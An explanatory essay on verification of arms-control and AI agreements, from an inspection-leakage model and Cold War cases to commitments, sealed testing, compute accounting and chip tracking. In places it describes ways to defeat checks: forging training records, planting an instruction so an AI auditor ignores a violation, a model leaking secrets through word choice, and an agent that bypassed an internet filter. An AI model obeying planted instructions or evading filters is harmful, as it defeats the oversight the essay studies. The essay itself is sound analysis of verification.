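1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_A is what A would get from a conflict in which it used the inspectors' information, and V₀ is what B gets when there is no deal. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute over all periods, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The 1 on the left is the current period's share of that value. The rest of the left-hand side adds up what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. A could exploit what it has learned, and B could expel the inspectors and then arm. If these payoffs add up to more than there is to share,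 no division will keep both states in the deal.

We can model leakage by letting openness shrink the surplus, so that S = 1 − c(τ − 0.2), where c measures how quickly inspections give away military information. If c is 0.2, a deal works once τ reaches about 0.385. If c is 1, no deal works, because the left-hand side of the first inequality never rises above 0.38 and B's temptation is still 0.44.

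That is a simplification, because it assumes that B loses nothing when A gains from a conflict. More often B loses what A gains. The surplus then stays at 1, and the second condition is the one that limits openness. Suppose that without a deal the two states would end up in conflict. Expelling the inspectors and arming would be worth 0.49 more to B than having no deal (a one-in-five chance of gaining 3, less a cost of 0.11 after allowing for the delay). B therefore needs at least 0.49 of the surplus, which leaves at most 0.51 for A. A will keep to the deal only if it could gain no more than that by exploiting the inspections. The figures in the table are based on A gaining c(τ − 0.2) and B losing the same amount.

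| Leakage rate c | Lowest τ that deters B from cheating | Highest τ that A would not exploit | Is a deal possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 | yes, between these values |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | no |

At a leakage rate of 1, the full conditions allow a moderately intrusive deal, although the simplified version ruled out every deal. As leakage rises, A needs better terms to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward B, so the lowest workable τ rises too. At a leakage rate of 2, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy A would also tempt A to attack, and B, knowing this, keeps the inspectors out.

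Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections leaked nothing, however great the temptation to cheat. This result relies on their assumption that B can't make much progress in a single period. With the numbers above, though, B has a one-in-five chance of succeeding before A can react, and with W − V at 6, B would cheat even if A were certain to detect every attempt.

How much unrelated information an inspection reveals depends on what else is kept at the site. Nuclear fuel comes from a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without seeing much else. Turning the fuel into a weapon is quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors looking for it would have to visit many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants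 but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think critics who wanted complete transparency may have been asking for a deal that Iran could not safely accept.

### Iraq after 1991

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and kept economic sanctions in place until inspectors were satisfied. Iraq destroyed the weapons but obstructed the inspectors. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Investigators then found that the weapons were gone.

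Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspections to the trade-off. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, so the US needed thorough inspections. But it was also trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. They wanted to question the security organisation that had hidden the weapons, which also protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

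Pauly argues instead, in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, that Iraq held back because it came to believe that the punishment would continue whatever it did. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had not received even "a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that the UN would lift sanctions immediately, but the UN did not. Saddam later told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors.

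According to Pauly, Iraq also feared that each new admission would make its accusers angrier, so it admitted only what it thought they already knew. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected in August 1995 with many of its secrets, Iraq led inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm he owned. The CIA concluded years later that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden. At the time, however, the revelations convinced Western governments that Iraq was skilled at deception and had more to hide.

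The two explanations fit different parts of the record. Fear of a coup can't explain why Iraq stripped a centrifuge laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and rebuilt it without traces of enriched uranium. The laboratory had no role in protecting Saddam, and plotters would have learned nothing useful from an honest account of it. Pauly's explanation fits this better. It also fits the timing, since Iraq stopped most of its concealment in 1995, after Kamil had given the secrets away. But the danger to Saddam better explains the objections to inspecting the palaces. Pauly accepts that American demands threatened the regime and that this mattered, especially after 1998.

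By then the US wanted a new government in Baghdad, which made its inspectors dangerous to Iraq and its promises of sanctions relief hard to believe. Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said in 1997 that her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. In the model, A always gives B the reward if that leaves A better off than having no deal. But if Pauly is right, Iraq expected no reward, so it had nothing to lose by being caught. Even safer inspections would then not have led to a deal, whatever the level of monitoring.

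American officials also inferred too much from Iraq's refusals. They treated these refusals the way observers in the unravelling argument treat silence, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be refusing in order to protect the regime. In Dye's terms, the officials underestimated the chance that Iraq had another reason to keep quiet.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

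Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was because anyone could see a battleship being built. Construction took years, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship "from one source or another". The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspections. Armies and air forces were different because an army could expand quickly by calling up trained civilians, and a factory making airliners could soon make bombers.

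Inspectors could have checked armies and air forces, as the Allies had shown in Germany after the First World War. Britain objected because inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material had become. Its ministers worried about what France would learn, since Britain had promised to defend it against Germany. One minister feared that inspections would show the promise to be "of no use at all". The US feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

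During the Cold War, officials described the problem in much the same terms as the model. A secret CIA estimate of 1951 warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the two governments discussed freezing their numbers of missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American officials privately decided that inspections of some of their own plants would not be in their interest either. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, a similar agreement that relied on satellites instead. Satellites could see silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

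This comparison is imperfect evidence for the theory because the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse in 1964. Coe and Vaynman note in an online appendix that a freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the US. By 1972, both the satellites and the Soviet arsenal had improved.

The negotiations over the 1987 US-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles are more informative because many participants left records. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could be hidden from satellites. The US at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the demand when its officials considered that Soviet inspectors could visit factories that made stealth aircraft and radar. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one factory on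 each side, using equipment that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

The American demand for inspections had been partly insincere. The appendix cites evidence that the US sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviets would refuse and look less open. In 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered inspections more intrusive than the US wanted, and American negotiators asked to exclude some of their own sites.

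Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they needed to hide. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, "all that shame". His political colleagues overruled him. The military had presented inspections as a security risk, but Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the opposition to them had mostly been an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies.

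Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, take this as evidence that the trade-off depends on each side's beliefs about what it must keep secret, and that those beliefs can change. This makes the theory harder to test. Gorbachev wanted a treaty for other reasons, and his government may have decided that inspections were harmless because it wanted to sign. Coe and Vaynman's use of internal documents helps, but the documents record what officials thought and argued, not how much an inspection would have revealed. The arms races Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't mean that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

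### What an inspector would see in a data centre

AI training takes place in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. Suppose two rival governments agree not to allow training runs above a certain size without an independent safety auditor's approval. An inspector would need to know how many chips a data centre has and what they have been used for, but would probably learn much more.

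The number of chips and how they are connected would help a rival estimate how capable the next model will be. The locations of power lines, cooling equipment and guards would help someone planning sabotage. This matters most in the situation Patell and Guest describe, in which a frightened rival is considering an attack, because the rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Records of what the chips had done could reveal a training method, and access to the machines could expose customers' data or the model's weights.

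Some of this leakage is more harmful than the model allows, because Coe and Vaynman assume that A benefits from what its inspectors learn only if there is a conflict. A rival that learned a better training method could use it immediately without breaking the agreement. The inspected side would therefore lose out even if the agreement held, and would want better terms to compensate.

The trade-off should be milder at sites that civilian companies own and where little else is secret, such as some data centres. It would be more severe at a data centre that also handled a defence ministry's work. Both sides also have to be able to admit inspectors safely. The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and in that version no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

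A rival can see some things without permission. Like a battleship, a large data centre is hard to hide during construction, because satellites can photograph the big building, heavy power supply and cooling equipment it needs. But from outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks like one that runs an online shop, just as a bomber factory looked like an airliner factory. Spies may find out more, but a government that relies on them has to decide how much of their evidence it can show.

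If the rivals followed the example of SALT I, they would limit what they can see, such as the number of very large data centres or their total power supply. Such a limit would also restrict harmless computing. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that the economic cost might have been too high. A limit on power would also become less effective over time, as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing.

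### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. He proposes that governments check compliance with rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips through mechanisms built into the chips, such as an activity log that would show signs of any tampering. He concludes that, with substantial preparation, the concerns about secrecy would be no worse than those states have already overcome in nuclear agreements. Baker did most of this work as a contractor for OpenAI, one of the companies that such rules would restrict.

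His examples show that states will accept a good deal of exposure. Nearly all states have told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, where their nuclear energy facilities are. The US and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Some states let inspectors work near centrifuges whose designs are secret, and under the New START treaty American and Russian inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover that hid their shape. Hosts escort the inspectors and check their equipment. In 1998 the IAEA reported that it knew of no substantiated leak of the information it had collected since 1970.

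Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear inspection system faced one at least as great and still succeeded. This shows that states can overcome such a difficulty, but not that they usually do. He studied agreements that governments reached, so his examples leave out failures such as the interwar talks on aircraft, where fear of inspection helped prevent an agreement. Coe and Vaynman also studied failures, and were more pessimistic.

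The nuclear comparison works best for the chips themselves. Nuclear inspectors can check a state's accounts by measuring its uranium, because any uranium taken from a store will be missing when they measure it. Likewise, a chip moved to a secret site will be missing from its original location. A large training run also occupies thousands of chips for long enough to give inspectors a chance to notice.

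The comparison is much weaker for a finished model. Copying its weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the original where it should be still can't tell whether copies exist elsewhere. Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Model weights are more like cyber weapons, which Coe and Vaynman thought would be harder to limit than warships of similar power, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian.

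The speed of cheating matters as well as its visibility. In the worked example, B's attempt to arm had a 20% chance of succeeding before A could respond. If that chance were above about 37%, with the other numbers unchanged, B would cheat even if A were certain to detect every attempt. A government that secretly copied a model it had trained legally could have it running at another site very quickly, so its chance of success might be well above 37%. An agreement on how governments use finished models may therefore be impossible even if inspections leak nothing.

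Leaks can also do more damage than they could in missile inspections. If an American inspector had learned something about a Soviet missile, the US would still have had to design and build its own, whereas someone who copied a model's weights would have the model. An inspector can count chips without going near the weights, but a device that records what the chips are doing sits very close to them. Baker recognises this danger, so his optimism depends on engineers developing ways to check the chips without exposing private data or creating new weaknesses, and he calls the preparations he proposes "tall orders".

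He also recommends that governments start with limited inspections and strengthen them later, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then every nuclear facility that a state declared. It began to look seriously for undeclared ones only after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. The older system also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. None of these countries had built a weapon before its programme was discovered or abandoned, largely because making nuclear material takes years. A similar gap in an AI agreement could be more dangerous, because a government that already had a copy of the weights could use the model long before anyone agreed on better inspections.

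## Proving a claim without handing over the secret

The soft covers used in New START inspections let American and Russian inspectors count each other's warheads without studying their design, but covers can't show whether other missiles are hidden elsewhere. To guard against this, as Baker describes, the two governments declared their weapons to each other, checked the declarations with satellites and inspections, and tracked missile tests with radar.

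The Open Skies Treaty protects secrets by limiting the sensors observers can use, rather than hiding what they observe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that the treaty lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country may either supply the aircraft itself or inspect the other country's aircraft first to check that it carries only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution.

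AI developers and governments need a similar method, because an inspector who sees enough of a model to check a claim about it may also see enough to copy it. Some methods use mathematics to hide the secret, much as the cover hid the warheads. Others restrict the machine that examines the secret.

### Fixing a document in advance

Anthropic's hashes of unpublished software flaws are an example of the simplest method, the cryptographic commitment. Suppose that in March a developer tests a model on 200 hacking tasks and writes a one-line report: "The model completed 37 of 200 tasks." It wants to keep the number secret until June, when its safeguards will be stronger, and then show people that it hasn't altered the report.

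The developer publishes a hash of the report in March. In June it publishes the report itself, and anyone can hash it and check that the two hashes match. If the developer had changed 37 to 12 in the report, the hash would be completely different, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second report with the original hash.

The scheme described so far would not keep the report secret until June. A rival who expects a sentence of that form can write out all 201 possible reports, from 0 tasks to 200, hash each one and see which code matches. The developer therefore adds a salt, a long random string, to the report before hashing it. A salt of 128 random bits gives each report about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions, and a rival who tried a trillion a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all. In June the developer publishes the salt with the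 report so that others can recompute the code.

Commitments can also make redaction easier to check. Suppose a developer splits a report into ten sections, hashes each with its own salt, and in March publishes a single hash of the list of ten codes. Later it publishes eight sections with their salts, but only the codes for the other two. Readers can rebuild the list and check its hash against the one from March. This shows them that the eight sections are unchanged and that exactly two are missing, but not whether the developer had a good reason to remove them.

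In March, outsiders learn only that the developer has committed to some file. In June, they learn that this file existed in March, provided that someone other than the developer recorded the date. They don't learn whether the report is true, since a developer can also hash a false report, or whether it was the only one. A dishonest developer could commit to three reports, claiming 12, 37 and 90 tasks, and open whichever suits it in June. Observers can guard against this by asking for a numbered list of commitments and questioning any that stay unopened. Anthropic's public ledger makes that possible because anyone can count the entries.

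### Proving a statement without opening the file

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. A commitment, by contrast, proves nothing about a document's contents until the developer opens the commitment.

As a small example, suppose a developer's secret is the exponent 7. It computes 2 to the seventh power, which is 128, divides by 23, and publishes the remainder, 13. The developer wants to prove that it knows the exponent without revealing it.

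1. The developer picks a random number, say 4, and keeps it secret. It sends the checker the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The checker picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The developer multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Because the remainders repeat every 11 powers, it needs to send only the remainder of 25 after division by 11, which is 3.
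4. The checker works out 2³ = 8 and compares it with 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8.

The two sides match because 2⁴ × (2⁷)³ equals 2²⁵. The checker doesn't learn the 7, because the developer's random number made every answer from 0 to 10 equally likely. A developer that didn't know the exponent could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 challenges, since anyone who can answer two can work out the exponent from those answers. Its chance of bluffing is therefore one in 11, and after ten rounds with fresh random numbers it is about one in 26 billion. With numbers this small, the checker could find the exponent by trying every possibility, but real proofs use numbers far too large for that.

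An AI developer might prove that its model's weights match a code it published in March and that they give particular answers to particular questions. The checker would learn that the answers came from the committed model without seeing any of the weights. The checker would have to trust the mathematics and the proving software, but not the developer or the chip maker.

The obstacle is the amount of computing, because the proof has to cover every step of the calculation and a large model performs billions of steps for each word it writes. A proof about training would have to cover all the steps that produced the weights.

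Most current proposals for checking AI agreements therefore depend on more physical methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose six largely independent "layers" of verification that rely on chips, monitoring devices and people. None of the layers is based on zero-knowledge proofs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, do call some of their methods zero-knowledge, but these include secure data centres that report only whether a claim is correct. Secrecy there depends on guards and sound hardware, which can fail in ways that a mathematical proof can't.

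### A sealed machine for running tests

Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties combine their secrets for one agreed purpose. Suppose a government institute has secret test questions about weapons and a developer has secret model weights. Each encrypts its material so that only an agreed program, which both can examine beforehand, can read it on a particular chip. The chip runs the test and signs the result with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so that nobody else can forge the signature. The institute learns the result but not the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't train its model to pass them.

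The institute might try to extract the developer's secrets through its questions. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" and having the program block access to individual weights. Each result would then carry at most one bit, so a thousand tests would reveal at most a thousand bits, while a model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion. This protects the weights better than other secrets, because even one bit is sensitive if it reveals whether a model can help design a nerve agent.

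The checker also needs to know that the model it tested is the one released, since developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart propose that the chip hash the weights and code during the test and sign the hash, then do the same when the model is serving customers. If the hashes match, the models are the same. Any change would alter the hash, so they also suggest a tamper-resistant record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

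All this depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign any result. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would keep the key safe from a determined state. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time and wasn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. That risk may be acceptable to a regulator testing a cooperative company, but probably not to a government whose rival keeps the chips in its own building.

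According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, in which they used existing versions of Confidential Computing to run safety evaluations confidentially. Because the partners were willing, the pilot can show whether the procedure is practical but not how the hardware would stand up to a partner that wanted to cheat.

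Parties that don't trust the chip can instead secure the room around it. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", in which the checker supplies and runs the chips, so it knows that nobody has tampered with the test. The developer controls the surrounding space and what leaves it. It blocks radio signals, monitors the screens and checks departing staff for storage devices. A bribed guard might still let information out, but the developer already takes that risk in its own data centres.

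### Re-running part of the training

Some rules concern how a developer trained a model, such as what data it used, but a sealed test examines only the finished model. To let others check the training, the developer can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, along with the code and data used between them. In a trusted cluster, the checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the first to the second, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones, which should be nearly the same. The checker then reports the result, while the weights, code and data can stay inside the cluster.

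Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer has forged 50 of them. A checker who re-runs 20 random segments has about a 35% chance of missing every forgery. Re-running 60 segments reduces that chance to about 4% and uses only 6% of the original computation. But if the developer has forged only one segment, a checker who re-runs 60 has a 94% chance of missing it.

A developer may need to forge only one segment to cheat. It could join the records of two different runs and present them as one, so that only the join is false. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need little compute and that the checker can apply to every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

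A developer could also hide finished weights in the training data and have the supposed training code copy them in. No amount of re-running would expose this, because the code would copy in the same weights each time. The checker can make the trick harder by inspecting the code and requiring verifiably random starting weights and data order. Models also tend to memorise the examples they saw most recently, so the checker can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it.

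Baker and colleagues cite experiments that support these defences, but say that testing has been limited and new attacks may be invented. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its training data during training, as it often does in reinforcement learning. Even an honest re-run may not match exactly, because results depend partly on the type of chip and its random behaviour. The checker therefore has to allow some margin for error, which a cheat can try to stay within.

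### Accounting for computing power

Re-running a declared training run can confirm that it took place, but the same chips may also have done undeclared work. Compute accounting checks for this by comparing the work the chips could have done with the work the developer declared.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. The developer declares work totalling 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the checker confirms this declaration by sampling. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the chip-hours this work took depend on how close the chips came to full speed.

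| Average share of full speed | Chip-hours the declared work took | Chip-hours left over | Equivalent in chips running for 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 19.4 million | 2.2 million | 1,000 |
| 50% | 15.6 million | 6.0 million | 2,800 |

If the checker assumes 40% efficiency and the developer has secretly reached 50%, the developer has 1,800 more chips to spare than the checker thinks. If the checker assumes 50% to be safe, an honest developer that manages only 40% will appear to have 2,800 chips unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency that developers can achieve in practice and helping honest ones reach it. A developer could also pad its declarations, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice, so the checker has to look for duplicates and pointless calculations.

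Sensors could provide a second estimate. An electricity meter can show that a chip was busy, but it can't directly show how many useful operations the chip did, since chips can run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of full speed. A device that recorded the data passing between servers would show more, but the traffic could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds, so the device could keep only samples. Both sides would also have to trust the devices, and the developer would worry about hidden transmitters while the checker would worry about tampering. Baker and colleagues propose using simple designs that both sides have examined, and taking apart randomly chosen devices to check that they match.

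Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit that requires no access to the developer's code. Engineers would connect a group of, say, 128 chips so that they could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model writes, but not the constant updates that thousands of chips exchange when they train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables in person and with cameras, and would learn almost nothing about the model. The limit would also hinder permitted uses that send a lot of data, such as generating video. A training method that needed less communication could defeat it.

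### An AI reader with no memory

Fixed tests suit questions that the checker can specify exactly in advance. But whether a developer followed its own safety plan may depend on code, emails and meeting notes that outsiders cannot list beforehand. A human auditor could follow up anything odd but would remember what they read. This problem is hard enough that Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors. An AI model could do the reading instead, because its operators can wipe its memory afterwards.

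The two sides would agree on a model and hash it, so that neither could swap it. They would load it onto a sealed machine with the secret files and give it agreed questions, such as whether the training data contained forbidden biological sequences. The model could search the files, run experiments and design further tests based on what it found. It would send out a short answer, then a technician would erase the machine while both sides watched. Scher and Thiergart call a jointly built system like this an "evaluations bot". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar suggestion for company audits, in which AI would summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share.

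The checker would have to accept the answer without seeing all the reasons for it, because those might contain secrets. A developer could exploit this by planting a sentence in the files that tells the model to ignore a violation. The developer might also fear that the other side had trained the model to leak secrets through its choice of words, which is a good reason to limit its answers to "yes" or "no". Bucknall and colleagues warn more generally that rivals who build infrastructure together may plant backdoors, or hidden ways in.

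In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI systems might be ready for such work in one to four years. Models have become far more capable since then, but the work also requires a model that stays within its instructions. Neither side would trust its secrets to an agent like the one that bypassed OpenAI's internet filter in September 2026.

### What the developer never submits

Suppose a developer has trained two models, and the rules forbid the second. The developer can commit to an honest report on the first, prove facts about its weights, submit it to the sealed test, let the checker re-run its training, and give the AI reader every file about it. All the results would be true, but the checker would still know nothing about the second model, because these methods prove statements only about what the developer submitted and can't show that the submission was complete. Older nuclear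 inspections missed secret sites for the same reason.

Baker and colleagues split the problem into four parts. The checker has to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no large undeclared groups of chips. A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever the checker is least likely to catch it. If the checker would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre. Raising the 90% to 99% with better cryptography would leave its chance of being caught at 20%.

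#### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a violator might not need a large building. The most advanced AI chips, however, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Inspectors could register the chips there, follow them to declared data centres, count random samples, and install cameras to make sure none leave.

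Chips could also report their location. A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because signals can't travel faster than light. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. But if someone copies the chip's private key to another machine, that machine can answer in the chip's place, so this method has the same weakness as the signed tests.

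The plan works best for chips not yet made. Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Finding most of them would require honest declarations, sales records and some spying. A state that had set aside a few thousand chips before the agreement might keep them.

Baker and colleagues also propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, but they add a safeguard against missing chips. Manufacturers could build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence, which the checker would issue only for permitted work. Without licences, a hidden data centre would soon be of little use. Whoever issued the licences could cripple a rival's computing, so the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action. The scheme would also need tamper-proof hardware that engineers have not yet perfected.

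#### Asking the people

The other half of the RAND answer is to rely on people who can report what their employer left out. An engineer who sees a list of declared data centres may notice that the one she works in isn't on it. Public contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably omit many others, such as the people who maintain the data centres.

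Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 94%. With a team of 20 it is 18%, and a government could lower it further by picking the 20 for their loyalty. Automation may also help violators, because fewer people need to know the secret when AI does the engineering.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make employees more likely to talk, including rewards and anonymity. A developer could be required to send its relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the checker has secured. If they all go and stay for the same length of time, a visit doesn't reveal who talked. The two sides would agree beforehand on which questions the checker could ask, to protect secrets unrelated to the rules.

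Chips and people offer little protection against small violations. The RAND proposals mainly cover work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but a team could run a copied model on far fewer. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising answer is to keep the weights inside a few closely guarded data centres and monitor everything the model does there. That requires security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from copying the weights.

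### What is ready now

Both reports conclude that the simpler methods are closest to being ready for use. Scher and Thiergart say governments could set up chip registries, inspections, whistleblower programmes and interviews within a year, but the vast majority of their other methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues likewise think methods based on people need little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. They expect states could get round the chips and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress.

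They differ over what to rely on in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a government that urgently wanted an agreement could have one if it let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues give more weight to employees and intelligence agencies, and point out that the UN's nuclear inspectorate has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency doesn't need the other side's cooperation, but it may not be able to show its evidence to a third country.

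The verification methods that are ready now protect secrets less well than most of those that are not yet ready. An inspector who counts chips learns roughly how much computing power a country has, and an employee in an interview may say more than the question required. Counting chips doesn't require access to the model weights, but governments that can't accept even chip counts will have to wait for better hardware.

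How soon these tools will be ready depends partly on money. One leading design is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it. Baker and colleagues report that it received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that another $2–10 million was expected for similar hardware in 2025. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could take less than two years to design and test a version housed in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that audits able to rule out serious deception by a developer were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called on leading companies to start pilots.

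Rivals could do some of this research together before they agree on any rules. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safer subjects for such cooperation. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on ways to check compliance with nuclear agreements. In the early 1960s, the US also shared the basic design of a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The lock was simple enough that American officials could explain it without revealing anything important about the weapons.

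## When the evidence contains people's personal data

A developer that opens its code to an inspector, or lets its engineers be interviewed, mostly reveals its own secrets. It can waive its confidentiality, which is its interest in keeping its business information to itself. Other evidence about AI, such as what customers typed to a chatbot, consists of information about people outside the company. Those people have a privacy interest in controlling who sees that information, and the company cannot waive it for them.

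The same records often contain both personal data and commercially sensitive information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which describes how Anthropic studies its customers' conversations, notes that people share sensitive personal information with chatbots and that usage data could reveal a company's customers to competitors. A company that wants to hide such data from competitors can cite user privacy instead, which is a more sympathetic reason. One way to test this claim is to ask for a version of the data that would protect the users but not the company. For example, the number of requests a developer's safeguards blocked last month identifies nobody, so if the developer won't disclose it, user privacy is unlikely to be the reason.

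### Three claims that depend on personal data

Suppose a developer claims that hardly anyone uses its model to plan cyberattacks. The most persuasive evidence would be a large random sample of conversations, but this would also expose details about users' health, debts and marriages. Users can consent to share their conversations, but those who misuse a model are unlikely to volunteer. Public collections of conversations can also be unrepresentative for reasons unrelated to misuse. Tamkin and colleagues found that one of them, WildChat, contained a large number of requests for help writing instructions for image generators.

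The developer could instead publish how many conversations its automatic filters had flagged as harmful. This would expose nobody, but the filters flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's filters often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they caught only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

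Checking claims about training data can affect people who may never have used the product. To check whether a developer trained a model on a particular newspaper article, an outsider only has to search the data for that article. Checking that the data contains no medical records is harder, because the outsider has to look for material that should stay private and read some of it to identify it.

A developer can limit the exposure by letting outsiders search the data on its own premises, but it then also controls how well the check works. OpenAI did this for The New York Times and other news organisations that are suing it for copyright infringement. It provided laptops in a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco that the court described as "a very, very tightly controlled environment". In a motion to the court, the news organisations complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and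 say that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results from one of the machines (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The third claim is about who has access. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reserve their models' full hacking abilities for approved users. To confirm this, an outsider would need the users' names, proof of their identities and the reasons for approving them. Criminals could also use such a list to choose which accounts to steal. An auditor could reduce the risk by checking a random sample of accounts at the developer's office, without seeing most customers' records.

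Even a complete list shows only who opened each account. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic found several accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. To find out who is using a model, an auditor may therefore have to look at the accounts' conversations again.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Other AI models do the reading and pass on only summaries of large groups. The process works as follows:

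1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, arranged so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
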